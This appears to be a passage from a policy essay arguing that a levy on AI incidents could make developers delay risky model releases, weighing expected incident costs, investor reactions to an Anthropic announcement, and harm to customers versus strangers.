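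Waiting may cost a developer less than the sales it loses. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors might have valued a reputation for safety, but the rise is weak evidence of this because Amodei announced several other changes at the same time, and rumors of an AI breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating that weekend.

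Voluntary restraint also has limits. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it. A levy could make restraint more attractive to a developer that was undecided or less worried about safety.

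The levy needed depends on what an incident would already cost the developer. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost $1 billion in the delay example, waiting saves the developer an expected $200 million by cutting the chance of an incident by 20 points. The levy has to provide only the other $50 million, so the break-even rise is about 0.4 points instead of 2.1. If an incident would cost more than $1.25 billion, the developer waits even without a levy.

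Those other costs are probably highest when an incident harms customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition already pushes developers to fix faults that customers notice, such as false answers, because a more reliable model sells better. Customers have less reason to leave over harm to strangers, as in the Hugging Face breach. A levy would add most to a developer's incentives when strangers are harmed, provided the authority learned of the incident and counted it.
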